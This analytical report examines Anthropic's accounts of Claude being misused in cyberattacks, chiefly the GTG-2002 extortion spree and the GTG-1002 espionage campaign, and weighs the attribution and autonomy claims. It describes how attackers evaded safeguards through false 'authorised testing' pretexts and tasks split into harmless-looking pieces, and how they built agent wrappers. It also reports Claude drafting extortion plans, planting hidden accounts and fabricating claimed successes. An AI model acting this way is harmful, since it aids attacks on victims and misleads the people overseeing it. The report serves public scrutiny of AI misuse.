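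Anthropic gives three reasons for suspecting a link to the Chinese state. The hackers used methods similar to those of Chinese government-backed groups, they wrote mainly in Chinese and asked for replies in Chinese, and their targets matched China's strategic interests in Southeast Asia. Their use of Chinese is weak evidence of who employed them. The methods might be better evidence, but Anthropic does not say which ones it recognised.

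The choice of targets is better evidence of a link to the state. NCSC New Zealand's *China state-sponsored actors target networks globally*, a warning about other intrusions, explains that data stolen from telecoms companies can help Chinese intelligence services track people's communications and movements around the world. But criminals can also sell such data. Anthropic thinks the campaign was probably meant to collect intelligence, but it names no known group, gives no level of confidence and never calls the hackers state-sponsored. The published evidence supports calling them "state-linked", but not much stronger than that.

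### GTG-2002 and "vibe hacking"

Anthropic calls the extortionist GTG-2002 and the method "vibe hacking", after "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in plain words and lets an AI write it. Klein said the campaign appeared to be the work of one person outside the United States, Gizmodo reported. The hacker copied victims' files and threatened to publish them instead of using ransomware.

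Anthropic said the operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Semafor's *Hackers use Anthropic's AI in large-scale cybercrime attempt* (2025) reports that the hacker extorted at least 17 companies, but Anthropic does not say how many of the 17 organisations received a ransom demand, and some were not companies.

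Anthropic's report gives slightly inconsistent ransom figures. One passage gives a range of $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, while in another the demands occasionally exceeded $500,000. The ransom notes set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. It is unknown how many victims paid, if any.

The dates are also unclear. In November Anthropic wrote that it had identified the operation in June, but The Hacker News (2025) placed it in July. Gizmodo reported that the operation lasted more than three months. The August report does not give that figure, but it says the hacker reached the 17 organisations "in just the last month", which could have been the final month of the period Gizmodo described.

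### A text file as a wrapper

Claude Code already had most of the functions a hacker would need from a wrapper. The hacker ran it on Kali Linux, a free operating system that comes with tools for penetration testing, and added a file of standing instructions called CLAUDE.md. Programmers normally use this file to tell Claude how they like their code written. The hacker used it to claim that the work was authorised security testing, list preferred methods of attack and explain which targets to put first. Claude Code gave the model this file as background for every interaction, so the hacker did not have to explain the job each time.

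Anthropic calls the file "simply a preferential guide". It did not put the steps of the attack in a fixed order, and Anthropic says that Claude still made both tactical and strategic decisions. Anthropic's engineers had therefore built nearly all of the wrapper, for ordinary programmers, and the hacker added about a page of text.

The hacker was probably experienced or had copied the file from someone who was, because Anthropic's reconstruction of it includes a seven-step checklist for newly entered networks and several specialised techniques for stealing credentials. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic published only simulated versions of the file, the session summaries and the ransom notes.

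With these instructions, Claude scanned thousands of VPN endpoints, the gateways employees use to log in from home, and picked out vulnerable ones. Inside a network, it looked for the most important servers and extracted credentials. It also disguised the hacker's tools as Microsoft programs. When the first attempts to get past antivirus software failed, it came up with others, which LAMEHUG could not have done.

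Claude then sorted the stolen data and looked for ways to make money from it. It wrote "profit plans" that compared blackmailing the organisation, selling the data and blackmailing the people named in it. An Anthropic investigator said in the video that Claude found one church's donor records and suggested that the church might pay to keep the donors' names and the amounts they gave secret. The ransom notes quoted victims' financial figures and appeared on their computers at start-up.

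### What the hacker decided

Anthropic has described the hacker's role in different ways. OODA Loop reported that Klein told The Verge Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". Three months later, Anthropic compared the case with GTG-1002 and wrote that humans had been "very much in the loop". Klein was presumably comparing the operation with earlier chatbot use, which was much less automated. But Anthropic has not published how many commands the hacker typed, approved or corrected, so outsiders cannot tell how much Claude did alone.

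The details Anthropic has released show roughly how the hacker and Claude divided the work. The hacker chose extortion and wrote the instructions. The targets were whichever organisations used a certain type of VPN that the hacker had credentials for or expected to get into by guessing passwords. According to the investigator, the hacker would "gently nudge" Claude during the intrusions. In a simulated session summary, the hacker had turned off confirmations, which suggests that Claude could run commands without asking each time.

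Claude decided how to get further into a network, which data to take and how much money to demand, then moved on to the next victim. After the theft, the hacker stepped in again and asked Claude to analyse the data and devise extortion schemes. Anthropic does not say who chose between the schemes or dealt with the victims afterwards, but it was probably the hacker.

### Why a criminal case matters here

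Anthropic reports no link between GTG-2002 and any government. The case matters because any intelligence service could get everything the hacker used: a coding assistant, a text file and free testing software. The victims included a defence contractor, from which Claude extracted documents covered by American arms-export rules. The hacker wanted these documents as leverage, but they would also have interested an intelligence service, which could have obtained them the same way.

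In mid-September, about three weeks after the August report appeared, Anthropic detected GTG-1002, the Chinese state-sponsored group, using the same coding tool with much less human direction. There is no sign that the group had learned from the criminal. Its software was far more elaborate than a text file and would have taken time to build, so the group may well have started work on it before the report came out.

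In 2025 a lone criminal was already using a less automated version of GTG-1002's method before Anthropic caught that state group, so criminals may not have picked up the technique from states. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that the method had since spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

GTG-2002 was not a typical criminal, however. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, drew on more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels and found little evidence that AI had widely disrupted the technical side of cybercrime. AI had mostly replaced copied code and cheat sheets, and it helped skilled people more than beginners, who found ready-made scripts more useful. The study deliberately leaves out state hackers, and it does not contradict Anthropic's account, since a capable loner might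 not discuss his work on a forum. But it gives good reason not to assume that many criminals were working like GTG-2002.

### Adviser and operator

The Vietnam campaign shows that the number of tactics a model helps with is a poor measure of its role. Claude helped with almost all the catalogued tactics, but the hackers apparently acted on its advice in the victims' networks themselves, much as the Gemini users had done. GTG-2002, the hacker behind the extortion spree, handed that work to Claude and could then reach 17 organisations in about a month. Anthropic compares this to the output of an entire criminal team.

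These cases don't show that operating is faster than advising by any particular factor, because Anthropic does not give the number of victims in Vietnam and the two actors wanted different things. An extortionist has to get in, steal something embarrassing and announce the theft. A spy may want to stay in a telecoms network unnoticed for years, so nine months could be a sign of success.

Hackers' tools were also changing during those nine months. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Klein said hackers were still copying and pasting from chatbot conversations in March 2025. Once Claude Code was available, they used it to produce scripts faster. The Vietnam campaign had lasted nine months when the report appeared in August 2025, so it must have begun by about the end of November 2024, probably with the older method. Anthropic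 does not say which Claude product the hackers in that campaign used or whether they switched.

### Why the Vietnam campaign lasted nine months

Anthropic does not explain the delay or say that it stopped the campaign. It says that after "extensive analysis" it added monitoring and shared intelligence with the authorities. It does not mention closing any of the campaign's accounts, though it does say that it banned GTG-2002's. The omission may just be because the entry is short. Another brief entry, on a Russian-speaking malware developer, does not mention a ban either, and Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists banning accounts as a normal step in the team's work.

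The best clue to the delay is that Anthropic's investigators found the Vietnam actor, and apparently GTG-2002, through "ad hoc threat hunting", which means that people went looking for suspicious activity without waiting for an automatic alarm. Anthropic did have automatic checks at the time. When North Korean hackers opened four Claude accounts on 22 October 2024, these checks banned two of them before the hackers had entered any prompts, and the hackers then abandoned the other two. They had used internet addresses and domains that Google and the security firm Silent Push had already linked to North Korea.

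The Vietnam hackers may not have left such an obvious trace. Their requests could also have passed for penetration testing. Anthropic's staff said in the video that they cannot block all hacking questions because defenders ask many of the same ones.

Anthropic may also have noticed the hackers much sooner than nine months after they started. It doesn't say when they made their first and last requests or when it discovered them. Investigators could have found them early and watched them, or found them late and reconstructed the campaign from old conversations. In the GTG-2002 case, Anthropic says it banned the accounts as soon as it discovered the operation, but the hacker had already targeted at least 17 organisations. Anthropic then began developing an automated screening tool for that kind of activity, and said it was also running new detection systems in response to the Vietnam case.

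## September 2025: how the GTG-1002 espionage campaign worked

In mid-September 2025, one of Anthropic's automatic checks flagged suspicious use of Claude Code. Investigators found hackers attacking several organisations at once, with Claude doing most of the hands-on work inside a wrapper the hackers had built for the purpose. Anthropic has high confidence that the Chinese state sponsors the group, GTG-1002, though it has published only part of its evidence. Anthropic's September 2026 report refers to "GTG-10002, as previously reported", which appears to be the same group, since the report gives all hacking groups five-digit numbers.

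The investigation took ten days. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, testified under oath in December 2025 that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first attack it could confirm (transcript in House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). That attack therefore came no earlier than about the start of September, and the hackers had at most three and a half weeks from then until the investigation ended.

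### About 30 targets

Anthropic says the roughly 30 targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. It confirmed only "a handful" of successful break-ins, and The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) reports as many as four. Some coverage confused the number of targets with the number of break-ins. CyberScoop, for example, wrote that the group had breached at least 30 organisations.

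Four successes would mean that the hackers got into about one target in seven. It is hard to say whether that is a good rate without figures for similar campaigns run by people. Spies also don't need a high success rate, since a single technology company or ministry may hold enough information to justify the whole effort.

Anthropic has not named any of the victims. It told The Wall Street Journal that the hackers did not succeed in breaking into the US government, but would not say whether they had tried. They stole sensitive information from some victims. In June 2026 Guru and colleagues added that the group had compromised "government and critical infrastructure targets across multiple countries". The November 2025 report does not mention infrastructure operators, but American officials count banks and chemical plants as critical infrastructure, so the later description may refer to the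 same victims.

### The parts of the wrapper

GTG-1002 built a system around Claude Code, whereas GTG-2002, the extortionist, had added little more than a page of instructions to it. Anthropic's Klein told CyberScoop that the system would start work once an operator entered a target and clicked a button.

The campaign centred on orchestration code, ordinary software that kept track of each attack. It recorded what Claude had found, moved the attack from one phase to the next and collected the results of many separate sessions. It also adjusted its next requests based on earlier results. If Claude found a login page running old software in one session, for instance, the code could store that finding under the right target and open a new session to examine the page.

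Some of the operations ran for several days, and a model starts each session without information from earlier ones unless software supplies it. These records let Claude resume an attack where it had stopped, without the operators having to explain the situation again.

The orchestration code assigned tasks to multiple copies of Claude Code, which served as sub-agents. Each had a narrow job, such as scanning for weaknesses, checking whether a stolen password worked or extracting data. Graham testified that the hackers spread these copies over many accounts and used them against different targets. The hackers also used a network that hid where their traffic came from.

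Anthropic's report is not entirely clear about whether Claude or the orchestration code divided up the work. In one passage, the framework uses Claude to break a complicated attack into small tasks. In another, Claude is an "execution engine" inside a larger automated system, and the orchestration code manages the phases. Both could be true if the code set the order of the phases and Claude planned the steps within each one. Anthropic has not published the code or Claude's instructions, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the plan the hackers had written in advance.

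Claude reached its tools through MCP connectors, also called servers. Anthropic describes five kinds:

- Remote command servers let Claude run commands on machines set up for penetration testing.
- Browser servers let it open and examine websites.
- Code analysis servers helped it look for security flaws in programs.
- Testing servers let it check suspected flaws systematically.
- Callback servers told it whether an exploit had worked.

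An exploit can succeed without producing a visible reply, so a penetration tester may write one that makes the target contact a server the tester controls, known as a callback server. If the message arrives, the exploit worked. Callback servers gave the hackers a way to check whether an exploit had worked without relying on Claude's own account.

The tools behind the connectors were mostly free and open-source, and included network scanners, password crackers, and programs for attacking databases or reverse-engineering software. Guru and colleagues report that Claude Code ran on Kali Linux, as it had for GTG-2002. The campaign's entry in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, classes the group's penetration-testing servers as hijacked machines, but Anthropic's report calls them "dedicated" and does not say that they belonged to anyone else.

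The group wrote very little malware. It put its programming effort into connecting existing tools to Claude and making them work together over a long operation. Klein said that this was the hardest part of the system and took the most human labour. The hackers also had to set up servers and make sure that each step ran correctly. Anthropic does not say how many people built the system or how long it took them.

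Guru and colleagues counted 30 techniques used by GTG-1002, across 13 of the 14 tactics in the ATT&CK catalogue. Dozens of medium-risk users had each tried about as many. Yet GTG-1002 scored 100 out of 100 on Anthropic's risk scale, and Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the way it linked the techniques together. The score is not proof of this, because it also depends on the harm a group did or could have done.

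### Choosing targets and finding a way in

In Anthropic's account, the operation had six phases, and people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign. The phases overlapped because Claude had to explore a victim's network again after getting inside.

Human operators did almost everything in the first phase. They chose the target organisations and entered them into the framework, which then set Claude to work on several at once. The operators posed as legitimate security testers and gave Claude tasks that looked harmless individually.

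In the second phase, reconnaissance, Claude did nearly all the work. It used browser and other tools to list a target's systems, study how people logged in and note possible weaknesses. It kept the information on each target separate and catalogued hundreds of services in all. In one successful break-in, it mapped the victim's internal network and identified the most valuable systems, including databases and the software that coordinated the company's automated work.

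Klein told CyberScoop that Claude would send back a list of everything it had found and would not start the penetration test until a person had reviewed it.

The third phase was finding a weakness and breaking in. Anthropic published an example with timings, in which Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. The table lists the events of that example in order.

| Claude (1 to 4 hours) | Operator (2 to 10 minutes) |
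|---|---|
| Scanned the target's systems and mapped what an outsider could reach | |
| Found a flaw in a web server and researched ways to exploit it | |
| Wrote an exploit, confirmed through a callback that it worked and reported the result | |
| | Reviewed the findings and approved the break-in |
| Used the exploit to get in and secured a foothold | |
| Looked for internal services and administrators' pages | |

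The flaw was a server-side request forgery, which lets an outsider make a web server send requests to machines the outsider cannot reach directly. Such flaws are well known, and Graham testified that the campaign used no fundamentally new methods of attack. But Claude had to find this one on a particular server and write an exploit for it.

The operator approved the break-in only after Claude had tested its exploit on the target and confirmed that it worked. Any disruption or alarm the tests caused would therefore have come before a person approved the break-in. The table's example also leaves out the earlier review that Klein described, so the operator may have spent more time on a real target than the table suggests.

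### Stealing credentials and data

In the fourth phase, Claude collected credentials from inside the network and used them to reach other machines. It queried internal services, extracted login certificates from configuration files and tested the credentials it found on databases, internal programs and logging systems. It worked out on its own which credentials worked on which systems. The operators reviewed the stolen credentials, approved their use to reach other machines and gave separate permission for especially sensitive systems.

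Guru and colleagues describe how this worked in a victim's cloud, the rented computers on which a company runs its software. Claude used the flaw in the public web server to pass commands to the machines behind it. It collected digital keys and tokens there, including some from the service where the victim stored its secrets, and used them to move around the cloud. It also adapted its approach when it came across unexpected systems, such as one for signing software packages, whereas a fixed script would have needed instructions for them in advance.

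Claude had the most freedom in the fifth phase, data collection. At one technology company, it searched databases, extracted records, picked out proprietary information and sorted it by value to an intelligence service. In Anthropic's second timed example, Claude spent two to six hours on a database and the operator spent five to 20 minutes.

| Claude (2 to 6 hours) | Operator (5 to 20 minutes) |
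|---|---|
| Logged in with stolen credentials | |
| Mapped the database and searched its tables of user accounts | |
| Extracted account details and scrambled passwords | |
| Identified the accounts with the most privileges | |
| Created a hidden account for later access | |
| Downloaded the results to a "local system" | |
| Sorted the data by intelligence value, sensitivity and usefulness, and wrote a summary | |
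| | Reviewed the findings and approved what to take |

In this example the operator stepped in only at the end, after Claude had copied the records out of the database and left a way back into it. The "local system" was probably a machine inside the victim's network, because Guru and colleagues say Claude gathered and compressed the files and a person then directed the download to the hackers' own machine. From one victim, Claude prepared tens of thousands of internal workflow records and system design documents. The operator could still decide what left the network, but refusing the download would not have undone the intrusion.

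Claude may have saved the hackers as much work by sorting the data as by stealing it. Spies who copy a large database normally need people to read it, often in a foreign language, before they know whether it contains anything useful. Claude gave the operators a summary to review, though they would still have needed someone who knew the subject to judge whether it was right.

The sixth phase, documentation, ran alongside the others. Claude kept structured text files recording the services it discovered, the credentials and data it took, the methods it used and the attack's progress. It did not need the operators' approval to do this. The operators could use the files to restart an interrupted operation or pass it to a colleague.

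Anthropic also says evidence suggests the group handed its access to other teams once it had collected the intelligence it wanted, but it does not describe the evidence or identify the teams. If those teams received working credentials or hidden accounts, closing the group's Claude accounts would not have shut them out. The victims would have had to find the hidden accounts and replace the stolen passwords and keys.

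### The operators' share of the work

In the two timed examples, the operator spent about 3 to 6% as much time as Claude, if one compares the shortest times with each other and the longest with each other. An operator who needed ten minutes for every four hours of Claude's work could, in theory, run 24 such attacks at once. Anthropic does not say whether these times are averages or come from particular break-ins. Both examples end in success, but most of the group's attempts failed, and failures may have taken more of the operators' time.

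Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed the remaining 10 to 20% of the effort. Outsiders have questioned the 80 to 90% figure. The human share is larger than the examples suggest, possibly because it includes preparing targets and checking doubtful results, but Anthropic has not published its calculation. The estimate covers running the operations and does not appear to include building the wrapper.

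Graham testified that the hackers had used Claude to do the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator, a figure he called preliminary. Klein gave CyberScoop a similar estimate of about ten people. Both men work for the same company, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The comparison also covers only the day-to-day hacking. It leaves out the work of building the wrapper, which a group with many targets could spread over all of them.

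The speed of the requests supports the claim that people were not directing each step. At the busiest times, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, which is faster than anyone could type. Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" in its public summary and corrected this the next day. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote out, so Anthropic concluded that the model was analysing stolen information rather than writing explanations for a human reader.

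The operators' remaining role was to approve, stop or question Claude's actions. Klein gave The Wall Street Journal examples of their replies, from "Yes, continue" to "Oh, that doesn't look right, Claude, are you sure?" The last reply suggests that they read at least some of the results critically.

It is unclear whether the hackers needed all these approval points or simply wanted them. Graham told Congress that the attack still "fundamentally required" a person at various points and that the models requested permission before moving on. But a spy agency has its own reasons to leave such decisions to people. Breaking into a foreign ministry can cause a diplomatic crisis, and using a stolen password can alert the victim. A careful service might insist on approving both steps even if its software made no mistakes. Guru and colleagues lean towards this view of the final download, which they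 take as a sign that the operator kept control of the most important decisions.

### False results

Claude sometimes told the operators that it had succeeded when it had not. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that Claude would also falsely claim to have got into an internal system.

Anthropic's descriptions of how often this happened differ. Its full report says that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data", while Graham testified that the models "frequently hallucinated", meaning that they made things up. Anthropic has not published an error rate or how many hours the operators lost.

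According to Anthropic, the operators had to validate every result Claude claimed, which made the operation less effective. Some errors would have been easy to catch. A false password fails when tried, and a failed exploit sends no message to a callback server. The wrapper could have run these checks automatically.

Other errors were harder to catch. If Claude described an ordinary company document as a valuable secret, only someone who knew the subject well enough could recognize the mistake. Claude may also have overlooked a weakness or discarded a valuable file, and an operator who read only its summary would not have known. Anthropic reports the false successes but does not say whether Claude missed anything.

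The handful of break-ins succeeded despite these mistakes, but the mistakes limited how many operations one person could supervise, because every extra target produced more claims to check. In November 2025 Anthropic called hallucination an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. By September 2026 it was describing other operations that had run for hours or days with minimal human supervision, although people still chose the targets and reviewed the results.

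### Anthropic's response

One of Anthropic's several systems for detecting suspicious activity raised the alarm. Graham mentioned classifiers, which sort activity by how dangerous it looks, and YARA rules, which describe telltale patterns for software to search for, but he did not say which kind had caught GTG-1002. No such alarm had exposed the Vietnam actor.

Anthropic's staff investigated the alarm at once. Over the next ten days, they banned accounts as they identified them, so the hackers may have kept using some accounts after Anthropic had closed others. The company notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate and worked with the authorities. The investigators also used Claude extensively to analyse the enormous amount of data they had collected.

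At the hearing, Congressman Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken about two weeks. Graham said the attackers had used a hidden network, split the attack into harmless-looking pieces and deceived the model, which limited what Anthropic could see. Magaziner replied that a request to find someone's vulnerabilities should raise a flag immediately. Blocking all such requests, however, would also shut out defenders.

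Anthropic gave technical traces of the attacks to partners, including other AI developers with which it had threat-sharing agreements. The traces could help a developer find the same hackers if they moved to another model. Klein told CyberScoop that the company did not want to release them to the public. Anthropic published its report on 13 November, about two months after the alarm.

Anthropic also improved its classifiers for hacking, began prototyping a system to detect autonomous attacks early, and worked on new ways to investigate operations spread over many accounts. By June 2026, according to Guru and colleagues, safeguards on its most capable models could block prohibited requests, such as those for ransomware or mass data theft, as they arrived. Anthropic had also started a programme to verify security professionals so that they could keep using its models for riskier work that both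 attackers and defenders do.

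## How well the GTG-1002 claims are supported

Anthropic made four main claims about GTG-1002: that the group worked for the Chinese state, that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, that this was the first documented attack of its kind, and that some of the break-ins succeeded. Outsiders still cannot test any of these claims directly because only Anthropic holds the records, though its staff have since given more detail to journalists and, under oath, to Congress.

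### The link to the Chinese state

Anthropic's November 2025 report expresses high confidence in the attribution but gives no reasons, as The Record's *Chinese state hackers used Anthropic AI systems in dozens of attacks* pointed out. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets matched the likely goals of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency. He said the hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and stopped for a Chinese holiday, and that there was other evidence he could not reveal. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's transcript, Graham gave Congress a similar list in December and added that the hackers took lunch breaks.

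The infrastructure could be the strongest of this evidence. If the group used servers that investigators had already tied to a Chinese agency, coincidence would be unlikely. But Anthropic has not identified any of the servers or named the earlier groups. The targets are weaker evidence, because every major spy service is interested in technology companies and foreign ministries. Activity during office hours suggests salaried staff, but hackers can fake their hours, and Taiwan, Singapore and Western Australia share China's time zone.

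A Chinese holiday would reduce the number of possible attackers, but neither man said which holiday he meant. Anthropic dates the confirmed attacks to September 2025, when China had no nationwide public holiday. The company may have meant earlier activity on the same accounts, or a minor observance.

Some critics asked why Chinese spies would use an American product. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she would have expected them to build something in-house, and suggested that they wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. But the hackers tried to hide their traffic, which is hard to reconcile with wanting to be seen. Graham told Congress that they chose Claude because American models were the best available, and he credited American limits on chip exports to China for that lead. Anthropic was asking Congress to keep those limits, so it had an interest in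 this explanation. Microsoft, OpenAI and Google had already reported Chinese groups using ChatGPT and Gemini, so the choice of an American model was not unusual.

China rejected the accusation. Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said he was not familiar with the specifics but called such accusations groundless, according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington told The Wall Street Journal that the United States was using cybersecurity to "smear and slander" China. Neither man addressed any detail of the case, and China answers most hacking accusations this way, so the denials are little help in judging the claim. But Lin had a point about evidence, because Anthropic had published almost none.

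Evidence that Anthropic has not published may justify its high confidence in its attribution. The public evidence alone better supports MITRE's more cautious wording, "likely China nexus".

### What the 80 to 90% measures

Anthropic says it based the percentage on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. It has not published the underlying numbers, and its descriptions of what it measured vary. In the full report, Anthropic wrote that Claude did 80 to 90% of "all tactical work", but in its public summary it applied the figure to the whole campaign. Graham called it a share of the campaign's tasks in his written testimony and a share of the work that had previously required people in his spoken testimony.

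The two timed examples in the report allow a rough check of the 10 to 20% share that Anthropic attributes to people. In the first, a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. Assuming they took turns, the operator's share of the elapsed time was smallest if two minutes of review went with four hours of Claude's work, which gives 2 ÷ (2 + 240), or 0.8%. It was largest if ten minutes went with one hour, which gives 10 ÷ (10 + 60), or 14%. In the second, a database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to 20 minutes, so the operator's share was 1.4 to 14%. People therefore accounted for roughly 1 to 14% of the time, usually less than Anthropic's figure.

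Counting actions gives a different result. Anthropic lists 14 actions by Claude in the break-in and two by the operator, who reviewed the findings and gave approval, so the human share is 2 out of 16, or 13%. In the database theft it is 2 out of 11, or 18%. Both figures fall within Anthropic's range, so the company may have counted something similar across the campaign. But the result depends on how finely the work is divided. Anthropic lists scanning a target's systems as one action, though it could have taken hundreds of requests.

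Neither calculation includes building the wrapper, which Klein called the hardest part. If that took three programmers a month, it would add about 500 hours of human work. If Claude had then carried out both examples at their maximum length for each of the 30 targets, it would have worked for 300 hours and the operators for 15. People would have done 515 of the 815 hours, or 63%. The 500 hours are a guess, but they show that the human share depends heavily on whether building the wrapper is counted.

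| What one counts | People's share |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time in the two examples | 1 to 14% |
| Listed actions in the two examples | 13 to 18% |
| Human decisions compared with requests to Claude | Under 1% |
| Working hours, if the wrapper took 500 to build | About 63% |
| The four to six critical decisions in each campaign | All or nearly all |

The last row matters most for judging who was responsible. An operator could approve a break-in within minutes, and could have stopped it by refusing. But Claude made some important choices before anyone reviewed them, such as creating the hidden account in the database theft.

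Anthropic also argues that the speed of the requests proves Claude was working autonomously, but any agent sends a stream of requests after a single instruction, so the speed does not show that people left Claude alone for long. Thirty sessions that each made one request every ten seconds would together make three per second, or more than 10,000 in an hour. The thousands of requests that Anthropic reports at the busiest times could come from a short burst.

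The claim that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the hands-on steps is believable, but that figure doesn't measure how far the campaign would have got without people.

### Doubts about Claude's performance

Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, the American government's civilian cyber defence agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but wrote that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had sped up, how often people had to intervene or how reliable the results were. Toby Murray, a computer security researcher at the University of Melbourne, also pointed to the missing detail and to the hackers' limited success. Anthropic has since described the operators' role more fully, but it has not published the prompts, the failures or an error rate.

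Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, doubted the 90% figure because linking the stages of an attack without human checks remains difficult. She also said in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* that existing frameworks and scripts could save similar amounts of work. Her objection about human checks applies more to Anthropic's publicity than to its detailed account, in which people did check the results between stages. In its public summary, Anthropic said the attack was "executed without substantial human intervention", but Klein told CyberScoop it was "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

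Dan Tentler, who founded the security company Phobos Group, asked why models like Claude give "these attackers what they want 90% of the time" when everyone else gets flattery, refusals and nonsense. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* took the quotation from Ars Technica.

Tentler appears to have misread the figure, which is Anthropic's estimate of how much of the work Claude did, not how often it obeyed. Anthropic reported that the hackers got plenty of nonsense too. The hackers also posed as security testers, which helps explain why Claude cooperated. Software that sends thousands of requests can keep going after many refusals, which would frustrate a person typing them. But Anthropic has not said how often Claude refused, so Tentler's question is not fully answered.

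There was independent evidence that AI agents could do this kind of work. At the December hearing, the cybersecurity investor Michael Coates cited a Stanford study in which an AI agent outperformed nine of ten professional penetration testers on a live network. However, an earlier study by Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University found that almost none of the popular models could attack a network of several machines on their own, The Record reported. GTG-1002's elaborate wrapper and human checks may partly explain the difference. The Stanford result makes Anthropic's account plausible but does not confirm what happened in September.

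### The claim to be first

Anthropic believed the GTG-1002 campaign was the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale" and the first documented case of an AI agent getting into confirmed high-value targets for intelligence collection.

The first claim depends heavily on the words "largely" and "at scale". Anthropic has been inconsistent about how autonomous the earlier GTG-2002 extortion spree was and has not given a percentage, so outsiders cannot tell how much more automated GTG-1002 was.

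The second claim is stronger. The Wall Street Journal reported that in the summer of 2025 the security firm Volexity had found China-backed hackers using language models to choose targets, write phishing emails and develop malware. Those hackers used AI to prepare their attacks, whereas GTG-1002 had an agent operate inside its victims' networks. LAMEHUG ran a model's commands on victims' computers, but it was not an agent. None of these earlier reports describes a state group using an agent as GTG-1002 did. An earlier group could have done the same undetected, particularly if it ran an open-weight model on its own machines.

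Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, told Live Science that the attacks were trivial but that AI had largely coordinated them, which was new. James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute agreed that the hackers had handed much of their work to AI but said "human orchestration still anchors key elements", according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025).

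### Evidence that the break-ins succeeded

Anthropic wrote that its investigators had "validated" a handful of intrusions but did not explain how. Claude had falsely reported successes, so the investigators could not rely on its summaries. They also could not see the victims' networks directly.

Anthropic had evidence besides Claude's own descriptions of the attacks. The tools' output passed back through the model, so the company would have had the actual database records that the hackers retrieved, or the message showing that an exploit had worked. Victims could also have confirmed the break-ins after Anthropic notified them, but the company has not said whether any did.

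The published details, such as the number of documents that Claude prepared from one victim, are fairly specific. Anthropic wrote that the hackers had got into "major technology corporations and government agencies". Taken literally, this means at least two of each, so at least four victims, which is the highest number The Wall Street Journal reported.

Anthropic had reasons not to exaggerate the attackers' success. Successful thefts showed that its safeguards had failed, and Graham repeated under oath that only a handful of attempts had worked. Lying to Congress can be a crime, though sworn testimony can still be mistaken. Some break-ins likely succeeded, but their number and the damage remain unverified.

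### Missing indicators and Anthropic's motives

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise and that the hackers' techniques were all "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". The security specialist djnn asked which tools the group had used, who was at risk and how a defender could recognise an AI agent in a network, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.

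Beaumont's complaint about techniques is consistent with Anthropic's account. Anthropic also said the tools were mostly ordinary and open-source, and its claim was that an AI agent had operated them. Tim Mitchell, a researcher at the security firm Sophos, told TechRadar that defenders had nothing new to defend against in this case but much less time to spot an attack.

The lack of published indicators is a more serious problem, because a match in another organisation's records could have supported the attribution or revealed a further victim. Anthropic shared indicators privately, which helps its partners defend themselves, but the public has no independent confirmation unless a partner publishes what it found.

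Anthropic has not explained why it could not have released even a partial or delayed set of indicators for GTG-1002. Volexity published indicators for its Chinese group in October 2025, and Anthropic published them for a Russian group, GTG-20006, in 2026. There are reasons to withhold them, since hackers can learn from published indicators which servers to abandon, and addresses in a network designed to hide traffic may soon go out of date.

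Some critics thought the report was mainly promotional. The security researcher Daniel Card called it a marketing stunt, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta released such models, so it also had a stake in the argument.

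Anthropic stood to gain from the report, which advertised Claude's abilities and supported the company's case for export controls. But Anthropic also disclosed that the hackers had deceived Claude, that Claude had helped them steal data, and that most of their attempts had failed. Anthropic's motives are a reason to want better evidence, but they do not show that the account is false.

### Confirmation since the report

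American officials have repeated Anthropic's claims without adding evidence of their own. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) described the campaign in detail when it invited Anthropic's chief executive to testify, but it cited only the company's report and The Wall Street Journal. At the hearing, Congressman Magaziner spoke of an AI-powered attack on American organisations, but Graham's written testimony mentions "foreign governments and global companies" and does not say whether any of those companies were American. When asked what the Department of Homeland Security and CISA could see of such incidents, Graham said he was not familiar with the specifics. Neither agency had a witness at the hearing.

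Defense One (2026) reported that in March 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, described a China-run extortion operation from August 2025, whose targets included government, healthcare, emergency services and religious institutions. Her description closely matches GTG-2002, which Anthropic has not linked to any government. American intelligence may have had its own evidence about that case, or someone may have confused it with GTG-1002. In either case, her remarks do not confirm the GTG-1002 espionage campaign.

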